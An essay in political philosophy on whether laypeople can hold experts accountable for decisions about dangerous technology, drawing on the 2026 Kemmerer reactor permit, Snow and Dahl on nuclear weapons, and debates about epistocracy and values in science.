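# Whether laypeople can hold experts accountable for technical decisions about dangerous technology

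## What accountability requires, and the argument that laypeople cannot supply it

Democratic theorists ask how people without specialist training can hold specialists accountable for technical decisions that may endanger them. The problem arises with nuclear weapons, power reactors, spaceflight, genetic research and, most recently, the most capable AI systems. In each field, voters, legislators, ministers and judges have to answer for decisions whose technical grounds they cannot check. C. P. Snow and Robert Dahl shaped much of the modern debate. Snow, a British physicist and novelist, warned that a few men were making such choices in secret. Dahl, an American political theorist, asked whether nuclear weapons justify rule by experts. A layperson is anyone without the training that a given decision requires, so a heart surgeon is a layperson about reactors. An expert knows far more than most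 people about a field and can apply that knowledge to new problems in it.

### A reactor permit in Wyoming

On 4 March 2026 the five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, authorised a permit for a nuclear power plant outside Kemmerer, Wyoming. The applicant was a subsidiary of TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded. The NRC (2026) described the plant as the first commercial reactor it had approved for construction in nearly a decade. Construction began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

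The plant will cool its core with liquid sodium instead of water. Sodium lets the reactor run at close to atmospheric pressure, which leaves much less force to push radioactive material out of a broken vessel. But sodium also reacts with air, water and concrete, and a leak can start a fire. The NRC's specialists explained both points to the commissioners in the *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025). They added that earlier reactors had demonstrated most of the design's key features separately, but that no single plant had combined them all.

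TerraPower's engineers had to explain the design to the NRC's staff, and the staff had to explain its conclusions to the commissioners. The commissioners sent nine written questions to the staff and the company and read the answers before deciding on the permit. They assessed whether the staff's review was sufficient rather than examining the application afresh. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, they declined to "second-guess" the staff's technical findings unless the review was incomplete, inadequate or poorly explained. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate group of technical experts, also supported the permit. It named several matters that need special attention before the plant may operate, including sodium fires and earthquake design. The plant will need a second licence to operate.

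The people who live around Kemmerer would bear the worst of an accident, and none of them took part in the decision. Other Americans have money at stake because the federal government has committed $2 billion to the $4 billion project, according to WyoFile's *Wyoming nuclear power plant receives federal approval for reactor construction*.

The experts also disagreed about how well the staff had done its work. The staff finished nine months early, which it credited to a core team, extensive audits and leaner paperwork, and it maintained that the faster legal review had skipped no safety matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group with its own nuclear specialists, said in *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* that the staff had cut its review short under pressure from Congress and the White House. A resident of Kemmerer can read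 both accounts in an evening, but would need to know which parts of a reactor review can safely go faster to decide between them.

### What it means to hold someone accountable

People use "accountability" loosely, often to praise any institution that behaves well. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

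The Kemmerer hearing fits this definition closely. The staff was the actor and the commissioners were the forum. The staff had to appear, because the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every application to build a power reactor. It supplied a written justification, answered questions and waited for a verdict. The commissioners could have refused the permit, and Bovens counts a forum's power to block a decision as a consequence. Under his definition, an actor accounts for what it has already done. The reactor had not been built, but the staff had already reviewed the application and had to defend that review.

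Bovens's definition requires that consequences be possible, but not that the forum impose them. Without that possibility, he argues, an actor merely provides information and nobody holds it to account. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her public standing through such publicity.

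Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

*Transparency* gives outsiders access to information. Anyone can read the public portions of the Kemmerer application in the NRC's online database, but a reader who finds the analysis weak cannot impose consequences on its authors. Bovens regards open information as a precondition of accountability because a forum needs something to judge, but publishing a document does not create a forum.

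*Participation* gives people a say before a decision. In July 2025 the NRC (2025) invited residents to two sessions in Kemmerer, where staff presented their draft environmental findings and gathered comments. The staff later revised the draft. Residents could influence the document, but they had no power to pass judgement on the staff. The agency had also offered people a stronger role, as parties to the licensing case, but nobody applied. In the Long Mott reactor case, a local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, did apply, and a licensing board granted it standing and admitted two of its objections. The company appealed, and in August the NRC (2026) dismissed the appeal as moot.

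*Consent* is agreement to bear a risk. A patient who signs a form before an operation has consented to it, but the signature does not oblige the surgeon to explain afterwards what went wrong.

*Control* is the broadest of the four, because it includes every way of directing what someone does. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month timeline for NRC reviews. A president can shorten a review this way without asking any specialist to justify anything. Accountability is the form of control that works through explanation and judgement.

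### The chain from voter to specialist

Voters delegate decisions such as licensing reactors, which means they give others authority to decide for them and keep the power to take it back. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the opposite way along the same chain. Civil servants answer to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at election time. Everyone in the middle is therefore both an actor, who answers to those above, and a forum, to which those below answer. Only voters and front-line civil servants have a single role. Political scientists model each link in the chain as a relation between a principal, who delegates, and an agent, who acts.

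In the American version, voters elect Congress, which wrote the Atomic Energy Act, and the president, who nominates the NRC's commissioners. Once the Senate confirms them, the commissioners oversee the staff. TerraPower's engineers, who know the design best because they drew it, are outside this public chain.

Technical knowledge declines quickly at higher levels of oversight. The staff includes the specialists who read the safety analysis line by line. The commissioners head what the NRC calls "an expert, technical agency", but whatever their own training, their standard of review kept them from examining the details unless something looked missing or unexplained. Above them, nearly everyone is a layperson. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming welcomed the staff's safety evaluation because the plant promised reliable power and well-paid jobs, according to her office's *Lummis Statement on NRC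 Staff Completing Final Safety Evaluation*. A senator can judge whether Wyoming needs power and jobs, but holding the office does not equip anyone to judge whether the staff was right about sodium leaks.

Voters are even further removed from these decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* surveys research finding that citizens of large democracies are poorly informed about politics in general, let alone reactor physics. They also use the same vote to judge taxes, wars and schools. And they would struggle to work out whom to blame. The Kemmerer review drew on 13 of TerraPower's technical reports, several teams of NRC staff, the agency's lawyers, the advisory committee and, on the environmental side, the Department of Energy. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for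 which part.

### The evaluation argument

A chain of this kind keeps experts under democratic control only if the people in its upper links can do a forum's work. The evaluation argument denies that they can. It has four premises:

1. A forum can hold an actor accountable only if it can judge whether the actor's decision was well made.
2. To judge whether a technical decision was well made, a forum must evaluate the technical reasons for it.
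3. Laypeople can say what matters and ask the right questions, but they cannot evaluate technical reasons.
4. With dangerous technology, laypeople cannot wait and judge the decision by its results either.

If all four are true, laypeople cannot hold experts accountable for technical decisions about dangerous technology. The experts may still be honest and careful, but nobody above them could make them be. Putting a second group of experts over the first, as Congress did with the commissioners and the advisory committee, does not solve the problem, because somebody must hold the second group accountable too, and in a democracy that responsibility ultimately falls to the electorate.

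A related argument goes back to Plato, who held that most people lack the talent to think well about hard political questions, that politicians must nevertheless flatter their opinions to win office, and that philosophers should therefore rule. The evaluation argument assumes less about people and reaches a narrower conclusion, that when experts make decisions, laypeople cannot meaningfully supervise them. It does not require laypeople to be foolish, since everyone is a layperson about most things, and it does not recommend that experts govern.

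**Premise 1** follows naturally from Bovens's definition, in which the forum passes judgement. A forum that could not tell good decisions from bad ones would praise and blame experts more or less at random, and an expert who knew this would have no reason to take more care. The premise fails if well-placed rewards and penalties can keep experts careful without anyone above them judging the decision itself.

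**Premise 2** often goes unstated, but Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes it explicit for AI governance: "Oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee." Rost applies conditions from Bovens to six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to AI developers' voluntary commitments. He argues that a gap in ability does the most harm where overseers have to follow the reasoning under review. He did all the ratings himself and presents the patterns he found as hypotheses, so the paper is better evidence that people rely on the premise than that it is true. His overseers are also often specialists, such as the officials who review medical devices, whereas the evaluation argument requires only the more ordinary gap between a specialist and everyone else.

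The Kemmerer file shows what evaluating technical reasons would involve. The staff accepted a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of what could go wrong in the plant, how often and with what harm. The calculation left out earthquakes, floods, high winds and fires inside the plant, which the company will add once the design is final. For earthquakes, the staff instead looked at how the company had classified its equipment and at the radiation doses that would follow if several systems failed together. This order of work may be sensible, or it may let construction start before anyone has found a serious flaw, depending on how well the staff's earthquake review substitutes for the missing calculation. Premise 2 fails if a forum can recognize good technical decisions without following the reasons, for example by looking for agreement among experts who have nothing to gain.

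**Premise 3** is compatible with laypeople identifying problems and asking important questions about a design. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problems lie. One of the commissioners' nine questions was whether existing fire-protection standards are suitable for a plant full of sodium, which any alert resident of Kemmerer might have asked. The staff and the company both replied that the standards were suitable for this stage, and the staff added that the detailed strategy for fighting fires depends on the final design. To judge whether that answer is sound or just puts the question off, one would have to know how sodium burns, what the standards cover and how much engineers can still change once construction is under way. The premise is false if laypeople with enough time and access to experts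 they can question can learn to tell a sound technical answer from a poor one.

**Premise 4** rules out judging the experts by their results, which is how people ordinarily judge experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing can see whether the pipe still leaks. Laypeople cannot judge the Kemmerer plant this way on any useful timescale. Its owner expects to finish construction by February 2031 and then wants to run the plant for 40 years. A serious accident would show that somebody had decided badly, but too late for the people it harmed. Years without an accident would be much weaker evidence that the decisions were good, because a flawed plant can also run for a long time without one. Premise 4 fails if dangerous technologies produce enough small, visible failures for laypeople to judge the experts before a large one.

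## The case from nuclear weapons: Snow's secret choices and Dahl's reply to rule by experts

C. P. Snow brought the problem to a wide audience in his Godkin lectures at Harvard in late 1960. He had selected scientists for British military research during the war, and he knew both men whose quarrel he described. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Jardine, 2012) quotes his central claim that in advanced industrial societies "the cardinal choices have to be made by a handful of men: in secret". Snow added that these men cannot know at first hand what the choices depend on or what may follow from them. He meant life-and-death choices, such as building the atomic bomb, using it in 1945, and developing the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles. He thought governments settled many public health questions the same way.

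Snow (1960), in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, said that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all made secret choices about weapons in effectively the same way, whatever their legal forms. The men with the final say were usually laypeople, as most prime ministers and presidents are, so they could not check the advice they received. Voters could not check the decisions because they did not know about them.

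Snow made his case through a story about two scientists. Henry Tizard was a chemist who led the government's committee on air defence from 1934. Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, was a physicist and Winston Churchill's closest scientific adviser. The Harvard Crimson reported from the lecture hall that they first quarrelled in 1935, when Tizard secretly chose to put radar ahead of other work and Lindemann attacked him for it. Radar helped Britain survive the air battles of 1940, so Snow's first example is a secret choice by a few men that turned out well.

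### Lindemann's estimate

His second example turned out badly. On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short paper on what bombing could do to Germany. He reasoned by multiplication:

- Raids on British cities suggested that one ton of bombs makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
- A bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost.
- Britain would build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943.
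- If half of their bombs fell on built-up areas, that would be 200,000 tons, enough to make between 20 and 40 million people homeless.

About 22 million Germans lived in the country's 58 largest towns. Lindemann concluded that bombing could make most of them homeless and would probably break their spirit.

Snow remembered the paper a little differently, as a claim that bombers could destroy half the houses in every German town of more than 50,000 people. Tizard studied the figures and judged the estimate five times too high. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who directed operational research for the navy, separately concluded that it was six times too high, according to Wilkie in *Massacre by miscalculation*. Snow recalled general agreement that the campaign was not worth concentrating on if the lower figures were right. Churchill backed Lindemann, and the campaign went ahead. Snow said that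 a postwar survey of the damage showed the estimate had been ten times too high.

Tizard had compared what the men and materials needed for the bombing could achieve elsewhere, as The Spectator (1965) explained, and concluded that attacking German submarines would bring a better military return. Neither he nor Snow based the objection on morality. Blackett later put the toll of the bombing at about 500,000 German civilians and 160,000 British and American airmen, while German war production kept rising. In a passage that Jardine quotes, Blackett wondered whether he and Tizard might have changed the decision if they had made people believe their "simple arithmetic".

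The arithmetic was indeed simple, but Tizard disputed the numbers that went into it. He expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and thought that no more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target, where Lindemann had assumed half. Those two changes cut the estimate from 200,000 tons to 70,000. A minister with no scientific training could have questioned the assumption about accuracy, because a report Lindemann himself had set in motion had found in August 1941 that fewer than a third of sorties came within five miles of their target. But Lindemann was counting on new navigation equipment, and Tizard objected that it would not be ready before 1943. To decide between them, Churchill would have needed to know something about radio navigation.

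The Cabinet tried to settle the dispute by asking a High Court judge, John Singleton, to examine the competing views. In May 1942 he reported that he doubted whether Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out on land, but Germany fought on for three years.

Historians and participants have since disputed parts of Snow's account. The origin of the figure of ten is uncertain. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of air raids, looked into it while Lindemann's biographer was at work. According to the archive's summary of Zuckerman (1961), *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*, he traced the figure to a memorial address by Blackett and found nothing about an overestimate in the American bombing survey's report on housing. Snow replied to his critics in 1962 by citing the official British history of the bombing. Jardine sides with Snow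 but grants that the debate continues. Snow also overstated the paper's influence on the decision. The air force had ordered the bombing of whole urban areas on 14 February, six weeks before Lindemann wrote, so Lindemann was defending an existing policy.

Snow concluded that a government must never again tolerate a "scientific overlord", a lone scientist among people who cannot check him. The most damaging correction to his argument is that Lindemann was not the only scientist Churchill could have listened to. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, points out that several scientists told the government that the estimate was far too high, and that Lindemann himself had brought Tizard and Zuckerman to Churchill's notice. In *Scientist-Overlord*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1962) saw the tragedy less in Lindemann's poor scientific judgement than in Churchill's poor judgement of Lindemann.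 A constitution that surrounds a prime minister with committees still cannot stop him from trusting a friend, and Toulmin thought that a leader should sometimes be free to do so.

Snow's remedy was education. He wanted schools to teach science to everyone, and he wanted people in power either to understand scientific reasoning or to work among people who did. He accepted that whoever supervises experts must be able to follow their reasons. The bombing dispute shows the limits of this remedy. A better scientific education might have made Churchill more suspicious of a figure that rested on one generous assumption, but he could not have learned from it when the navigation sets would be ready.

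### Choices that would be hard even in the open

In his 1953 essay "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process", Robert Dahl doubted that voters could judge nuclear policy even if governments published more. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints the essay's main passages. Dahl blamed secrecy for giving a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler ever had. But he argued that, "secrecy or no", atomic energy presented choices that defied "wide popular understanding and control".

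A government may have good military reasons to keep documents secret, and even if it releases them, it cannot make them easy to understand. Dahl observed that a small number of people settle most policy in every real democracy, and that the unusual degree of elite control over atomic energy might turn out to be a healthy system's temporary adjustment to something new. But he worried that such cases were multiplying and that traditional theories of democracy had no answer to them.

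### Dahl's case against guardianship

If ordinary citizens cannot understand the choices, one answer is to let people who can understand them decide. Dahl called this guardianship, permanent rule by a qualified minority whom the people cannot remove. Plato defended it, Confucius held a similar view, and Dahl found it again in Lenin's idea of a party that knows the laws of history. He examined it at length in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and summarised the argument that year in a lecture in Santiago, Chile. In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) chose nuclear weapons because he thought no other field supported guardianship better, so if the case for experts failed there, it would probably fail elsewhere.

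According to Dahl, guardians would need moral knowledge of which ends are worth pursuing and how much to sacrifice for them. They would also need instrumental knowledge of how the world works and what each policy would probably do. Finally, they would need virtue, the ability and will to pursue the public good instead of their own.

**Moral knowledge.** Dahl worked through five questions that anyone making nuclear policy has to answer: whether nuclear war can ever be justified, whether a country may threaten it to prevent it, when the country might use the weapons, what it may aim them at, and whether surrender could be better than fighting on. He drew on a 1983 pastoral letter in which the American Catholic bishops had publicly addressed such questions. An engineer can report how accurate a missile is, but choosing its target is also a moral decision, and it remains difficult even when the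 missile is accurate. A war game run by the West German defence ministry in 1962 produced between 10 and 15 million simulated deaths, although the players had aimed only at military targets. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and their training might even have dulled their moral judgment.

Experts do have some instrumental knowledge, and Dahl admitted that nobody could reasonably expect most people to have it. But he thought that experts had less of it than a ruler would need. Specialists learn one subject well by neglecting others, and no single science covers everything that policy requires. He suggested that anyone who believes their own discipline does should state their policies in a dozen fields and let the specialists in each one judge them.

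Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world works that their science does not test. Dahl's best example is the American decision to fit missiles with several warheads that could each strike a separate target. Many critics objected at the time, on common-sense grounds, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides replace these missiles with smaller, single-warhead ones. Dahl also described more mundane failures. As late as 1982 the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. The officer who had looked after the president's locked case of launch codes for several administrations recalled that no president could open it, because only aides and junior officers had the combination.

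Dahl argued that the experts' advantage shrinks until it disappears when outcomes are uncertain and values conflict. He imagined two strategies for preventing nuclear war. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second offers a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population.

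Expertise does not settle the choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the first strategy carries a 10 per cent risk of a war that kills everyone, and the second a 30 per cent risk of a war that kills a quarter of the population. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths will choose the second, because its expected loss is 7.5 per cent of the population rather than 10 per cent. Someone who cares most that the country survives in some form will also choose the second. But someone who wants above all to avoid a war will choose the first, because the second makes war three times as likely. A physicist has no more authority than a bus driver to say which of them is right. Real planners also lack these numbers, because there have been too few nuclear wars to estimate how often a given strategy leads to one.

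**Virtue.** Dahl's last objection depends on the difference between delegating authority, as Congress has done with reactor licences, and giving it up for good. Dahl considered the risk that delegates would abuse their position a serious problem, but a people that accepts guardians faces a different one. It alienates its authority, in Dahl's word, and must trust the guardians and their successors indefinitely. If that trust proves misplaced, it can recover its authority only by revolution.

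Dahl thought that experience was evidence against rule by experts. Authoritarian governments all over the world had claimed to be the true guardians of the common good. Their subordinates fed them distorted information, nobody could restrain their eccentricities, and none had found a satisfactory way to select good guardians or dismiss bad ones. Dahl wrote that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune, but an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination. He preferred democracy even in the ideal case, because only in a democracy does everyone share the freedom to make the laws they live under.

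### Does Dahl show that laypeople can check experts?

Dahl shows persuasively that experts lack most of what guardians would need, but his argument compares experts and laypeople only as rulers. To answer the evaluation argument, he would also have to show that laypeople have what they need to supervise experts, and he concedes in his account of instrumental knowledge that most of them lack an essential part of it.

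The distinction between delegation and alienation is weaker here than it first looks. Citizens who delegate authority keep the right to take it back, but to use that right well they must be able to tell when the experts have gone wrong. If they cannot, the experts may hold delegated power for decades on much the same terms as guardians. Dahl came close to this point when he imagined a defender of guardianship calling the existing nuclear planners guardians in practice, though not true ones.

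The missiles with several warheads are better evidence that people can judge a technical decision without following all the technical reasons. People who reasoned from ordinary experience of rivalry saw something that the planners had missed or discounted. They did not need to know how a warhead separates from its missile, because the crucial question was how an opponent would react. But the critics lost, and Dahl picked out their warning after events had proved it right. Somebody has probably warned on similar grounds against many weapons that caused no such trouble, so a citizen in the 1960s still needed to know which common-sense objections to believe.

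His argument about uncertainty is more useful to a supervisor. If expertise cannot settle the choice between the two strategies, an adviser who presents one as the technical answer has overstepped. A layperson can learn to notice this without knowing any physics, though it gives them only modest control.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Dahl's guardians are easy to argue against in one respect, because they hold all the power permanently. The American philosopher Jason Brennan makes a stronger case for rule by the knowledgeable in *Against Democracy* (2016). He starts from the jury. If jurors convict a defendant out of prejudice, or after ignoring or failing to understand the evidence, the defendant has a complaint against the verdict even if it is correct. Brennan argues that voters also impose high-stakes decisions on people who have not agreed to them, including children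 and those who voted the other way. In his view, those people are entitled to a competent decision, and a systematically ignorant or irrational electorate violates their rights.

Brennan considers giving extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge, restricting the vote to those who pass, or letting a council of well-informed people veto bad laws without making any of its own. These systems would not put philosopher-kings in charge, and they could keep elections, competing parties and free speech while spreading power among millions of people. Much of Dahl's evidence about dictators therefore does not apply to them. Brennan's argument also seems stronger when the danger is greater, since a person who may die in a nuclear war has at least as strong a claim to a competent decision as a defendant on trial.

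David Estlund, another American philosopher, argues that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet. Estlund grants that some people would govern better than others, but he argues that political authority has to be justifiable to those who live under it. Because reasonable people will disagree about who is wise, no group can claim office on the basis of wisdom alone.

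Estlund has since tested this reply in *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), where he describes democracy as symmetrical subjection. Citizens are subject to one another's power, but nobody has legal power over a person who does not have the same power in return. Weighted votes break that symmetry. The comparison with paternalism raises a difficulty, because adults may override a child's choices when the child's competence is low enough and the mistake would be serious. Estlund asks why a large enough gap in competence could not justify unequal votes in the same way. The rulers would have to be more competent than everyone else, and the others would also have to fall below some threshold. Political choices also affect other people, which makes them harder to protect from interference than a choice about one's own diet. He does not think the challenge defeats democracy, but he insists that democrats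 have to answer it, and cannot do so by pointing to equal rights alone.

Even if Estlund is wrong, Brennan's proposals would do little to help voters supervise experts. A citizen who passes a demanding test in economics and government is still a layperson about warheads. A smaller, better-informed electorate would still know far less than the weapons designers, and would have to deal with that gap in the same way as the current one. Estlund defends the public's right to be boss, but a boss can have that right without being able to tell whether the work is any good.

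### What Americans know about nuclear weapons, and how much say they want

In February 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,133 American adults about nuclear weapons, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner reported the results in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*. They found that 30 per cent called themselves at least somewhat familiar with nuclear policy, 31 per cent with the targets of American weapons and 20 per cent with their cost. They put familiarity with the weapons' effects at 53 per cent in their summary and 43 per cent in the body of the report, without explaining the difference. These figures measure confidence, since the researchers did not test what people knew. Still, 58 per cent said they did not know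 enough to judge whether nuclear weapons did them personally more good or harm.

Still, 62 per cent of respondents thought that the American people should have influence over nuclear policy, compared with 77 per cent for military leaders, 71 per cent for the president and 69 per cent for Congress. Sixty-one per cent were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Academics were the source of information that most people trusted, at 58 per cent, but only 48 per cent wanted them to have much influence. Many Americans seem to believe specialists without wanting to take orders from them, which is roughly Estlund's position.

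Six in ten of them wanted to learn more, but only about two in ten wanted to become more involved in shaping policy. Among those who did not want more involvement, a quarter thought they had too little influence to make a difference and 22 per cent said they would need to know more. Sixty-nine per cent would vote for a candidate who shared their views on nuclear weapons, but if those views were poorly informed, their votes would be too.

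### The minipopulus

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed a way to give the public a more informed voice without requiring everyone to study weapons technology. A "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, would study one issue for as long as a year and announce its conclusions. Members could meet through telecommunications instead of moving to the capital. They could hold hearings, debate and commission research, helped by a staff and a committee of scholars and specialists. One minipopulus might decide which issues most needed attention, and others would each study one of them. The legislature would remain in place. Dahl claimed that the judgement of a minipopulus would represent what the whole people would think if they had the best available knowledge.

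The proposal addresses the weakest point in the evaluation argument. The claim that laypeople cannot evaluate technical reasons is most plausible when they have jobs, children and only an evening to spare. A thousand people with a year, a budget and the right to recall witnesses are better placed to evaluate those reasons. Churchill had to choose between Lindemann and Tizard while he was running a war. A minipopulus could have asked each of them to explain the other's mistake, then questioned them again a month later. The proposal also avoids Brennan's unequal votes, because every citizen has the same chance of selection.

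Several difficulties remain. The specialists who advise the members could influence them through the choice of witnesses and background papers, so somebody would have to oversee the advisers. Nuclear targeting plans are secret, and a randomly chosen citizen would need a security clearance to read them. The members could not review a launch order, because a president may have only minutes to decide, but they could review the policy under which a president would give one. After a year of study, the members would know far more than their neighbours, who would have to trust their conclusions, though the members would at least have no career or contract at stake.

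Dahl also gave the minipopulus no power to impose anything. In Mark Bovens's terms, it could question and judge the experts, but only a legislature or an electorate that chose to act on its findings could impose consequences. Governments have since convened smaller panels on real technical decisions, and their record is a better guide to what laypeople can learn than Dahl's sketch is.

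## Whether questions of value can be separated from technical answers

According to the third premise of the evaluation argument, laypeople choose the questions and experts answer them. If the work can be divided this way, citizens could keep control of society's goals while knowing very little about how to achieve them.

In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) gave the best-known image of this division when he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows that it pinches and where, although the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. Dewey was answering Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who expected much less of the public. In 1925 Lippmann had compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row, who knows that the play affects him but cannot follow it. He thought outsiders could not judge the merits of a policy, only whether the people in charge kept to settled rules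 and were willing to submit their claims to open inquiry.

On Lippmann's view, a resident of Kemmerer can ask whether the NRC held the hearing the law requires, but not whether sodium is a sensible coolant. That is a real check, though experts can follow every rule and still get the engineering wrong. The shoe wearer in Dewey's example has a stronger check, because he can test the repair by walking in the shoe. This kind of test works badly for reactors because it may take 40 years.

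### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. These are what people value for their own sake, the limits they want the state to respect, and how much of one aim they would give up for another. Parties propose packages of aims, voters choose among them, and legislators bargain over the differences. Experts and officials then work out how to achieve the resulting aims. For example, economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but citizens decide how many lost jobs are acceptable in return for better pay.

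Christiano thinks citizens should choose society's aims because people come to understand their own values and interests through ordinary life, but don't learn technical subjects such as econometrics that way. He also thinks modern societies have no publicly accepted standard of moral expertise. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) argues that a person may privately recognise that a neighbour is wiser, but a state that gave the neighbour more power would publicly favour the neighbour's interests.

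The arrangement works only if officials pursue the aims that citizens chose and do not ignore the best available science. Christiano relies on four mechanisms to hold officials to both conditions. The first, which he calls solidarity, is that citizens and experts who share a party or a cause have reason to trust one another. Second, rival parties have an incentive to expose each other's bad science. Third, experts who make obvious errors lose their reputations, and politicians who rely on them can lose office. Fourth, overlapping understanding lets information pass between people who could not otherwise talk to each other. For example, an economist explains a model to a policy analyst who knows some economics, and the analyst explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to voters.

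Each translation loses something, and Christiano admits that a listener may learn a lot about two theories without learning enough to choose between them. He therefore has experts rule out the theories that no serious part of their field accepts, and politicians choose among the rest, sometimes without a good reason for their choice. His account also requires parties and interest groups to represent every part of society, and he acknowledges that they do not yet do so.

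The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija later persuaded Christiano that his original account was incomplete, because citizens could choose the aims and never find out whether anyone was pursuing them. Christiano now holds that they need reasonable grounds for confidence, and that the same four mechanisms can supply them, because rival experts will raise the alarm when a party's science becomes seriously deficient. But the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if someone would have raised one, and few outsiders could have done so about the secret weapons decisions that worried Snow. Christiano takes most of his examples from economics and says that physics loses much more in translation, so his mechanisms are probably weakest for warheads and reactors.

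### Values inside the answers

Christiano's division requires experts to report on means without letting their own aims influence what they report. Richard Rudner, an American philosopher of science, argued in 1953 that they cannot. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts a claim must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer can tolerate more doubt about a batch of belt buckles than about a poisonous ingredient in a medicine. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs had wanted to be that a test would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

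Suppose a regulator has to release a new technology or withhold it. Wrongly withholding a safe technology costs B, the benefit that people miss. Wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs L, the loss that it causes. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected cost of release is p × L and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) × B. Release is right only when p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

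p < B / (B + L)

If a disaster would be ten times as bad as going without the technology, the regulator should release it only when the probability of danger is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. Two people can therefore accept the same expert estimate of 1 per cent and disagree about release without either making a technical mistake. The one who thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad should release the technology, and the one who thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad should withhold it.

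An expert who reports only that the technology is "safe" has therefore chosen a ratio of L to B for everyone. AI companies make a similar choice when they decide which capabilities count as dangerous. The formula simplifies real decisions, since a regulator can usually order more tests, and some people refuse to put deaths and lost profits on one scale. That refusal is also a value judgement, and chemists and engineers have no special authority to make it for others.

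Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, defended the division in 1956. He argued that scientists should report how probable a claim is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide how to act on that probability. A scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals, so she cannot know how bad an error would be. Jeffrey's account would have the expert supply p and leave B and L to the public.

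This does not remove values from p, though it is good advice for anyone who has to brief a minister. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent has accepted the claim that the evidence supports 1 per cent and not 3. In a paper published in 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas found such choices at a much earlier stage of research. She described how pathologists had examined the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can estimate a risk. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely that they will allow a harmful one.

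Douglas thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must never replace evidence. That distinction protects science from wishful thinking, though it does little to help a senator who receives the final figure and doesn't know that anyone had to make a decision about the slides.

### Knowledge inside the questions

Technical knowledge also affects what laypeople can ask, because they may need an expert to tell them that they have a problem. People feel a tight shoe at once, but they cannot taste radioactive caesium in a lamb chop, and a patient whose cancer appears 20 years after exposure cannot tell from the symptoms what caused it.

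People can struggle to name even a harm they feel. Christiano's example is sexual talk in offices, which for a long time few people recognised as intimidating to women. It took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and to understand the effects of such behaviour, and he suggests that the women themselves may not have clearly understood them. He uses the case to show that people who sincerely believe in equality can still fail to see what violates it. The case also counts against his view that ordinary life teaches people enough about their own interests.

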